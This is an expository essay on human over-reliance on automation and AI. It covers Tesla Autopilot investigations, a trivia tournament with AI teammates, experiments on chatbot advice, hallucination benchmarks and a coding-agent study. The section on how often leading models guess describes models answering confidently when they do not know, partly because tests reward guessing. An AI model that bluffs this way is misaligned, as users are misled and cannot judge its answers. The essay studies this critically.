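Guide robots are still largely experimental, but millions of people drive cars that can steer themselves for part of a journey. In *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018) wrote that over-trust might soon become a problem in self-driving cars, as well as in emergencies. The best-documented case is Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. The driver has to watch the road throughout and take over as soon as something goes wrong.

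The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. Its staff reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for instance because the data were too thin or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver could have avoided or at least braked for. In 59 of the 109 crashes that investigators examined more closely, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash, enough time for a car on a motorway to cover about 150 metres. The agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and saw signs of foreseeable misuse in at least 13 fatal crashes.

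The laboratory result applies only partly to driving. People in the smoky hallway had seen the robot fail and had seconds to decide, whereas most drivers have seen their car do well for months and are not under pressure until the last moment. They are more like the owners of the cat-feeding robot, who checked less often with each week that it worked. Suppose a system misses a dangerous obstacle on one trip in 500, and a commuter makes 500 trips a year. About 37% of such commuters will get through the year without seeing it fail. From experience, they would conclude that the car can be left alone, which is badly wrong for a system that needs constant supervision.

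The investigation shows that many drivers were not watching the road when they needed to be. Because it started from crashes, it can't show how common this kind of over-reliance is. It also doesn't settle whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, which would require a comparison with similar drivers on similar roads who weren't using it.

Carmakers can respond by checking that the driver is paying attention. Autopilot long did this mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, which doesn't show whether the driver is watching the road. The regulator judged these checks too weak for a system that drivers could switch on almost anywhere. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for a software update that added more warnings. When the regulator closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the update worked, partly because updated cars had crashed and drivers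 could reverse some of the changes. Other manufacturers have similar problems. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems and found only one acceptable.

A system's name can also mislead people about what it does. In a survey of about 2,000 drivers that the same institute published in 2019, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". For each of four other system names, the figure was 33% or lower. Respondents judged only the names, so the survey is weak evidence about owners who have read the manual. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" in its marketing was misleading, and gave the company time to change it before facing a suspension of sales. In February 2026, the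 department said Tesla had stopped using the term in its marketing in the state.

Courts have had to divide the blame between driver and manufacturer. In 2019 a driver in Florida dropped his phone while using Autopilot and bent down to look for it. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. He testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. But he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides the system's cruise control, and Tesla argued that he alone was at fault. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver and one-third on Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

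The jury's division seems fair in principle. The driver knew that he was supposed to watch the road, but a manufacturer that can foresee such lapses is better able to guard against them. A more modest name may help a buyer on the first day, but after a few hundred uneventful trips it is likely to matter much less than whether the car detects that nobody is looking at the road and whether it keeps self-steering off on roads it can't handle.

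## A trivia tournament: choosing, muting and believing AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) distinguish between delegation and adoption. Delegation means handing over control before knowing what the AI will do, as a driver does when switching on self-steering. Adoption means deciding whether to use an AI's answer after seeing it. They observed the same people making both kinds of decision in a trivia tournament where skilled players had AI teammates.

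### How a match worked

Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 matches, some in person and some online. Each team had up to three people and two AI agents. A moderator read each buzzer question aloud, starting with the hardest clues, and any person or agent could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned 10 points. A wrong interruption lost the team 5 points and barred everyone on it from answering that question. The team that answered correctly then got a three-part bonus question, with each part worth 10 points.

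On each bonus part, the people first agreed on an answer by themselves. They then saw each agent's answer, confidence score and short explanation, and gave a final answer, which was the only one that counted. One part asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. The team said nitrogen. The agent RodeRunner answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the agent Magicarp answered nitrogen with 87%. The team kept nitrogen and scored.

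Volunteers built the agents in a four-week open competition. The paper's main text reports 16 agents, but its appendix lists eight, each combining one program for buzzer questions with another for bonuses. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek V3 and Command-R, and some passed a question through up to four models. The matches took place in June 2025, and much stronger models exist now, so the agents' scores are a poor guide to how current AI would perform.

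### Choosing and muting

Players knew the agents only by nickname and had no information about their past performance. Before each round, teams took turns picking agents, with the lowest-scoring team choosing first. They had to rely on what they had seen in earlier rounds, and they judged the agents fairly well. The correlation between teams' rankings of the agents and the agents' scores was 0.76 in person and 0.57 online, though with only eight agents in each tournament, the online figure was not statistically significant.

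Teams could also mute an agent, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An agent buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence, but the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. A muted agent still gave its answers on bonus questions, so a team could distrust an agent's timing and still use its knowledge, which Lee and See would call highly specific trust.

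An agent doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth leaving on. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5, so an agent that is right with probability *p* earns an average of 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5 points per buzz, which is positive whenever *p* is above one-third. The agents were right on about 71% of their buzzes, for an average of 5.6 points per buzz, and people were right on 80%, for an average of 7. Muting a typical agent therefore made sense only if a human teammate would probably have answered the question instead.

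Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on. Together they captured 79% of the gain available to a hypothetical team that knew every question and every agent's behaviour in advance. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much. These estimates leave out the bonus question that followed each correct buzz, on which teams averaged about 25 points. Including those points could change the best time to mute considerably.

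Compared with the imaginary team, 73% of mutings came too late, 18% too early and 9% at the best moment. This looks like over-trust, but the imaginary team knows that an agent is about to blunder, while a real team has to see some blunders first. Anyone who waits for evidence will usually be late by this standard. The early mutings were less common but came 9.8 questions too soon on average, so those teams gave up a lot of possible help. (The paper also reports that the average muting came 3.4 questions early. That is impossible if only 18% were early, by 9.8 questions on average.)

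### How often teams misjudged an answer

On bonus questions, a team could fail to use an AI's right answer or replace its own right answer with an AI's wrong one. The error counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Situation | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team wrong at first, then missed an AI's right answer** | 998 | 39 | 3.9% |
| Team had been confident | 178 | 30 | 16.9% |
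| One AI agreed with the team, the other was right | 31 | 20 | 64.5% |
| **Team right at first, then switched to a wrong answer** | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |
| The two AIs disagreed with each other | 245 | 11 | 4.5% |
| Neither AI agreed with the team | 62 | 8 | 12.9% |

The two headline rates, 3.9% and 1.7%, are probably too low. By Gor and colleagues' definition, the 998 cases should include only those where the team was wrong and an AI's output contained the right answer. But teams were wrong at first on only 57% of the 1,440 bonus responses, or about 824, so there can't have been 998 such cases. The researchers seem to have divided by every case in which the team was wrong, whether or not an AI had the right answer. Elsewhere they report that teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which implies that they missed 5.6%.

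The 1.7% figure has the same problem, because in at least 359 of the 666 cases both AIs gave the same right answer as the team and could not have misled it. When the AIs disagreed, which means at least one was wrong, teams that had been right switched to a wrong answer 4.5% of the time. The paper's conclusion that these players more often relied on AI too little than too much may be correct, but the headline figures overstate the difference.

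Many of the decisions were also easy. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in its own, and it then took an AI's answer 96% of the time. The paper's title comes from one team's habit of announcing "AI, take the wheel" when it did this. Wrong bonus answers carried no penalty, so a team with no idea lost nothing by copying. Using the AI well is harder when a team is confident but wrong, and teams in that position missed the AI's help 17% of the time.

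These figures may leave out some of the AIs' bad influence. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes teams that had discussed Luxembourg, the right answer to a question about capital cities, before the AIs drew them away by suggesting Bonn and Brussels. If a team had discussed the right answer but not settled on it, the researchers recorded its first answer as wrong, so they couldn't count a later move to an AI's wrong suggestion as over-reliance.

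### When an AI agrees with a wrong answer

Just over half of the missed answers came from only 31 cases, in which the team was wrong, one AI gave the same wrong answer, and the other AI was right. Teams failed to take the right answer in 20 of these cases. Confident teams missed it in 17 of 21 cases, and unsure teams in 3 of 10.

Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to welcome evidence for what one already believes. But a team has good reason to be more confident when an AI agrees with it, because trivia questions have thousands of possible answers and two parties who work separately rarely arrive at the same wrong one. In at least 183 cases in the paper's data, the team and one AI agreed on the right answer while the other AI was wrong. In 31 cases, the team and the AI that agreed with it were wrong while the other AI was right. Someone who always stuck with the shared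 answer would have been right in at least 86% of these cases.

The 64.5% failure rate therefore covers only the cases where a mostly good rule fails. Some teams may well have been biased too, since the confident ones hardly ever changed their answers. To do better, a team needed more than a count of votes. In one online match, Magicarp agreed with the players with 95% confidence and another agent disagreed with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, preferred the one that cited the wording of the question, and switched to the right answer.

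Agreement between two AIs deserves more caution. Six of the eight agents used a version of GPT-4o somewhere in their bonus program, so two agents could agree because they shared a model's mistake. Gor and colleagues report that teams were right every time they changed their answer to one that both AIs had given. However, they counted only cases in which the team or at least one AI had been right to begin with, so when the team was wrong and both AIs agreed, the case counted only if the AIs were right. The perfect score therefore shows only that no team gave up a right answer for a wrong one that both AIs had given.

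### Confidence scores and explanations

One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted why teams chose their answers. When teams changed an answer for a reason other than agreement between the AIs, they relied on their own knowledge of the subject in 75% of cases, and 91% of those answers were right. They relied on an explanation in 10% of cases, and 83% of those answers were right.

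Teams chose by the AIs' stated confidence in only about 11 of 307 cases (3.6%). They were right in six of those, or 54.5% (the paper's main text gives 52.3%), which is close to what guessing between two answers would give. Teams may have looked at the confidence scores only when they had no other way to decide.

There is still good reason to expect such comparisons to fail. The agents' builders worked separately and produced confidence scores in different ways, so two agents' scores don't mean the same thing. One agent used a single model for its answer, score and explanation, while another had a separate model to adjust the score. Suppose one agent reports 95% on questions it gets right 60% of the time, and another reports 75% on questions it gets right 80% of the time. Whenever they disagree, a team that follows the higher number picks the worse agent. Showing the scores side by side encourages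 this mistake. Each agent's scores may still be useful for comparing its own answers, and a team can learn to read them over several rounds.

Gor and colleagues also tested how well each of 57 features of the explanations, by itself, predicted whether the AI was right and which explanation a team would choose. Teams tended to choose explanations that contained quotations (70% of choices predicted correctly) or shared many words with the question (63%), but these features were weak signs of a right answer. A score for how well the explanation understood the question predicted correctness much better (76%) but had little to do with what teams chose. Only one of the leading features, whether the explanation tied its answer to particular clues, predicted both.

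GPT-4o scored the explanations for understanding and use of clues. It may have known many of the answers and could have rated an explanation highly because its conclusion was right. If so, players couldn't have used these features as well as the figures suggest. Teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues, but the study didn't vary the explanations experimentally, and questions with clear clues may be easier to judge.

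### Better than either alone

The teams' final answers were better than what either the people or the agents produced by themselves.

| Who answered | Bonus answers correct |
|---|---|
| The people, before seeing the AIs | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Whichever of the two agents was right, if either was | 77.6% |
| The team, after seeing the AIs | 81.7% |

The players' own first answers added little. A player or an agent had the right answer in 81.2% of cases, but the players were right and both agents wrong in only 3.6%. By contrast, exactly one of the two agents was right in about 36% of cases, so choosing perfectly between them would give an accuracy 18 percentage points higher than choosing at random. The players helped mostly by judging the agents' answers. A trivia expert who can't recall a composer's name may recognize it when someone else suggests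 it.

On average, teams also beat the better of their two agents. Across all the teams, at least one of the two agents was right 77.6% of the time, so the better agent's average accuracy can't have been higher than that. The margin was probably smaller for teams that had picked the strongest agent, since the agents' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

### Why most combinations do worse

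Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (+0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). The tournament's agents were better than its players, so this pattern suggests the teams should have done worse than their agents.

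An experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, described by Vaccaro and colleagues, suggests why the trivia players didn't make the agents' answers worse. It gave people the same kind of AI advice on different tasks, from an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI's own score. When identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the machine. People who score 55% on fake reviews have little basis for judging the AI's answers. The trivia players scored lower than the agents at first because they failed to recall answers, but they could still recognise good ones, so they seem to have been able to judge when to trust the agents.

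Feedback may be another reason. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answers as they went along. When participants got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When participants got both, people and AI together did better by 0.30, though the range of uncertainty included zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The tournament fits the pattern, because teams saw explanations and could follow how their agents did. When the two agents disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. But each round had its own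 theme, so some of the rise may be due to easier choices.

The questions also favoured teamwork, because the tournament's writers deliberately looked for ones on which people and AI could make up for each other's weaknesses. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that whether combining people and AI helps depends on how far they make the same mistakes, as well as on their accuracy. In tests on forecasting questions, however, current models did not meet the paper's conditions for a gain.

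The loss has persisted with newer AI, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, but the result agrees with their earlier one, which used conventional methods.

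In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work, though that comparison is exploratory. Muting divides the work in a similar way. Teams muted agents more often on music and spatial reasoning, which the agents handled badly, and left them on for literature and military history.

Stronger models could remove the teams' advantage. According to the mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person and an AI together can outperform either alone only while the AI is good enough to help but not to replace the person. This range narrows as their knowledge overlaps more. The agents of 2025 were apparently in this range. Better agents would leave fewer questions that only the people can answer, and if the agents also disagreed with each other less often, the players would have fewer disagreements to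 judge.

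## Chatbots that answer when they do not know

The trivia players could often recognise a right answer when an agent suggested it, and they saw how well each agent did over the rounds. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tax rule often can't judge the answer and may never find out whether it was right. Without a chatbot, they might admit that they don't know and ask a doctor or an accountant. A chatbot can answer almost anything, and it often sounds just as sure when it is guessing.

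### Six questions about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some had no help, while others had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong. Participants had to ask for the advice in the first four experiments, but it appeared automatically in the fifth.

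In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They neither earned nor lost money for saying "I don't know". The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
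| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, people with the AI were right about a third as often as people without it (9.2% against 27.5%). The advice therefore replaced right answers that some of them would have given, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

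Only the second experiment measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rose from 29.6 without the AI to 75.9 with it when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake. The abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits only the results with money at stake.

Putting money at stake helped somewhat. In the third experiment, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions with money at stake and 5.3 without it. In the fourth, people with the AI couldn't avoid seeing its advice, but money doubled their accuracy, so they must have rejected the advice more often. Some may have looked up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But people without the AI could have done that too, and money didn't make them more accurate in either experiment.

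Even so, people lost money by following the AI. In the third experiment, when money was at stake, participants with the AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without it. Answering paid off only for someone with a better than even chance of being right, but people with the AI were right on about 17% of the questions they answered, and people without it on about 46%.

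### Choosing questions that the AI gets wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know this, because nobody told them the right answers and they had no reason to suspect that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Someone who expected the AI to be right 80% of the time had good reason to answer, even with money at stake.

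The choice of questions makes clear that people mostly stopped answering "I don't know" when a plausible answer was available, even though it was wrong. It doesn't show how often this happens with the questions people normally ask, or whether they would be better off without a chatbot. The same fall in "I don't know" answers would have been an improvement if the AI had been right. The researchers never tested an AI that was usually right, so they can't say whether people would stop answering "I don't know" as readily with one.

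By July 2026, stronger models often answered five of the six questions correctly. The sixth question was what Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. She drives an old blue Toyota Aygo, but one model answered that she drives a scooter, another that she has no car of her own, and a third that she drives a different Toyota.

The scoring may also have exaggerated the results. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know". A participant hurrying through a survey for 30 pence might leave a box blank when working without the AI but copy the AI's answer when it was available, which would be weak evidence about their judgement. The researchers also accepted vague guesses, such as "green", "brown" or "blue" for the turtle and "a car" for Monica's vehicle, while someone who copied the AI's more specific answer, a Fiat 500, was marked wrong.

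### Right and wrong advice on the same puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided the first of these problems by giving people both right and wrong advice. In their first experiment, 359 people worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

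Of the 359 people, 121 worked alone and 238 could open a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

When people consulted the chatbot, they followed 92.7% of its right advice and 79.8% of its wrong advice. These rates cover only the puzzles on which people consulted it, which were a little over half. Across all the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, people consulted it and followed that answer about 42% of the time. The people who consulted it most also tended to trust AI more than others did, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice.

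Even among those who asked, the 79.8% overstates the harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach by themselves, so some of those who "followed" it would have been wrong anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. If all of the 14.3-point fall came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people opened the chatbot, wrong advice reduced the number of right answers by about 27 per 100 consultations. By the same reasoning, right advice increased it by about 46 per 100.

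A chatbot that was wrong about half the time still helped overall. People scored about 51% on average with it (71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong), compared with 45.8% working alone. If people responded the same way to a better or worse chatbot, having one would raise their score as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. But they couldn't tell when it was helping. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, and people who had faced more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

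Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They counted it as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot, got wrong advice and followed it. Across their three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got wrong advice followed it 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave didn't measure scrutiny, so that figure could include people who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, or who had already reached the same wrong answer alone.

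### What the model knows and what users think it knows

A chatbot's wording can hide how strongly the model favours an answer. Researchers can measure this because language models assign probabilities to possible next words. On a multiple-choice question, a model may give answer C a probability of only 46% and then write "The answer is C", followed by a paragraph of reasons.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's estimates of the chance that a model's answer was right. Participants made each estimate after reading the question and the model's answer with its usual explanation. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

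One of the two gaps the researchers describe is the calibration gap, the difference between how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy and how well people's estimates match it. People's estimates were much further off, mostly because they were too high on the multiple-choice questions. But the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants may have had a fair idea of how well a chatbot usually does but no way of knowing that these questions were unusually hard for it.

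That excuse doesn't apply to the discrimination gap, the difference between how well the models and people told right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it didn't reach the reader.

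In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

A friendly manner can also lead people to accept wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than the neutral one. They could check its answers online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked regardless of the question and others never did, so checking depended more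 on the person than on the answer.

Fast, fluent answers may also mislead people. Shaw and Nave expect users to think less when answers are fast and fluent, and Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to reply. Both ideas are plausible, but neither paper tested them by varying how fast or fluent the answers were.

### How often leading models guess

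Users would have less need to spot bad answers if models declined to answer when they didn't know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often they do this. It asks factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

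The leading models differ widely in how they behave when they don't know something. In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, the firm measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The rate is easy to mistake for the chance that an answer is wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and readers can work out the two chances from these figures. The table shows both for three models, with the last column calculated as if no answers were only partly right.

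| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly of any model on the test, but about one in four of its answers was wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right, but the answers it gave were far less likely to be wrong. Models would do better on everyday questions, because the firm has removed questions that had become too easy. The test also measures only what a model can recall, so a chatbot that searches the web may do better.

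Rates can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra later had a rate of 59%, but Artificial Analysis had changed the questions in October, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse.

Models guess partly because many tests reward guessing. If a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that admits ignorance. The net score removes the incentive to make unlikely guesses, because a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

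### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot could also answer and say how sure it is, as some robots rate their chances before a task. Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's own probability, both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap were smaller.

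But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. A warning marks an answer as doubtful but doesn't identify the right one. If a model gives its answer a 40% chance and the other three options 20% each, a person who knows nothing about the subject should still choose the model's answer. Participants mostly kept the model's answer. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

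An AI's admission that it is unsure should be more useful to people who can act on it. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had people answer medical questions with an AI and let them consult other sources. When the AI began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. But Yazan and colleagues report that people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

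### Declining to answer

When an unsure chatbot declines to answer, it avoids giving a wrong answer but sometimes withholds a right one. Compared with Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and about 9 fewer right ones. If declining does neither good nor harm, this tradeoff is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

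How confident a chatbot should be before it answers depends on its use. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot should answer only when its confidence is at least 90%. It would then withhold answers with 80% confidence, even though four in five of them are right. This is sensible for a nurse checking a dose but annoying for someone doing a crossword, so a single threshold will not suit both well.

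None of these experiments gave people a chatbot that declined to answer. People using one might say "I don't know" themselves, or they might ask a second chatbot that guesses.

### Thinking first

Other remedies try to make people think before they accept an answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several in a task about making meals lower in carbohydrates. Some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice with an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more.

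Making people ask for advice doesn't help much if they nearly always ask. In Marcoccia and colleagues' third experiment, participants with no money at stake asked for advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions. They said "I don't know" about as rarely as participants in the fourth experiment, who saw the advice automatically.

Deciding before hearing from the AI doesn't always protect people either. The trivia teams and Holbrook's drone operators both decided first, but only the trivia teams mostly kept their right answers. Deciding first probably helps mainly when people have good reason to stand by their answer, and the trivia players' knowledge gave them better reason than the drone operators' memory of a flashed image.

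Time pressure doesn't seem to be the main reason people accept wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice 72% of the time when they had asked for it, about the same as people with no time limit (75%). But among people who rejected the wrong advice, those under time pressure were less likely to find the right answer.

### Rejecting wrong advice without rejecting right advice

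In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Among people who opened the chatbot, this raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20% to 42%, though they still followed more than half of it. They rejected less of the right advice (8% instead of 12%), so they weren't simply more suspicious.

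The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. This matters because an employer can reward accuracy, but few people learn within seconds whether a chatbot's answer was right. Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without feedback and found only a modest improvement.

Tests of a remedy should check whether it also makes people reject correct answers, because chatbots are right more often than wrong on most everyday questions. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 times in 100, and a warning makes people reject 42% of its wrong answers instead of 20%. They catch about two more errors per 100 answers. But if the warning also makes them reject an extra 5% of the right answers, they turn down four or five more correct ones.

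Some of Yazan and colleagues' participants relied too little on the chatbot. They checked every answer because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for it. Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments can't detect the harm of relying too little, because their AI gave almost no right advice. A warning that made people ignore it completely would therefore have looked like a success.

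## Agents that carry out whole tasks

The agents in this section are language models that can also use tools, for example to run code, search files or send email. An agent asked to analyse a dataset or book a trip makes dozens of choices, most of which the user never sees, whereas a chatbot asked a question gives one answer that the user can accept or reject.

Even rare mistakes add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 20-step task correctly only about 67% of the time (0.98^20) if nothing corrects its mistakes. The user must either check each step or judge the work by how the result looks. Some steps, such as sending an email, take effect before the user has seen anything.

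### A finished analysis that predicts nothing

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists an assignment that a large technology company had used to hire data scientists. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. They had 30 minutes and a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas job applicants had several days and no AI. The participants thought aloud as they worked.

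The dataset did not record who had left, as the instructions explained, so participants had to invent a stand-in for leaving. When the researchers just gave the agent the instructions, it built the stand-in from the same data it then used to make predictions, a problem data scientists call label leakage. Suppose the agent labels everyone who works more than ten hours a week in the evenings as a leaver, and then trains a model to predict leavers from their evening hours. The model will be almost perfectly accurate because it has rediscovered the agent's rule, but no one will learn anything from it about who actually leaves.

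Fifteen participants got as far as a trained model. Eleven of the models had label leakage, and none of the 11 participants who had them noticed. Four of those participants were among the eight whom the researchers classed as experts, based on self-reported experience and skill.

People who left more to the agent finished more of the assignment. The table groups participants by how they began. Completeness is the share of the required work that appeared in the notebook they handed in, and validity is a score for sound reasoning.

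| How the person began | People | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the instructions to the agent | 9 | 33% | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 17% | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and broke up the task | 5 | 80% | 18% | 65% |

People who stayed more involved finished less of the work (a correlation of −0.59) but understood it better (0.73). One designer sent the agent only two messages and handed in a complete notebook, but couldn't explain how the model worked. A data scientist answered every question about the work correctly but had finished an eighth of it.

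According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weak. Participants who understood their work well averaged 62% for validity, compared with 51% for the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. The scoring also favours people who did less. The graders skipped any item that didn't apply, so a notebook with no model couldn't lose points for label leakage. The five people who explored the data first scored 65%, perhaps partly because they had fewer chances to make mistakes. The understanding scores have a similar problem, because they leave out questions about stages a person never reached.

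Expertise helped people understand the work only if they looked at it. Experts averaged 51% on understanding and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them handed the job to three more agents, didn't look at their intermediate work, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

People who reported more trust in AI beforehand were more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid.

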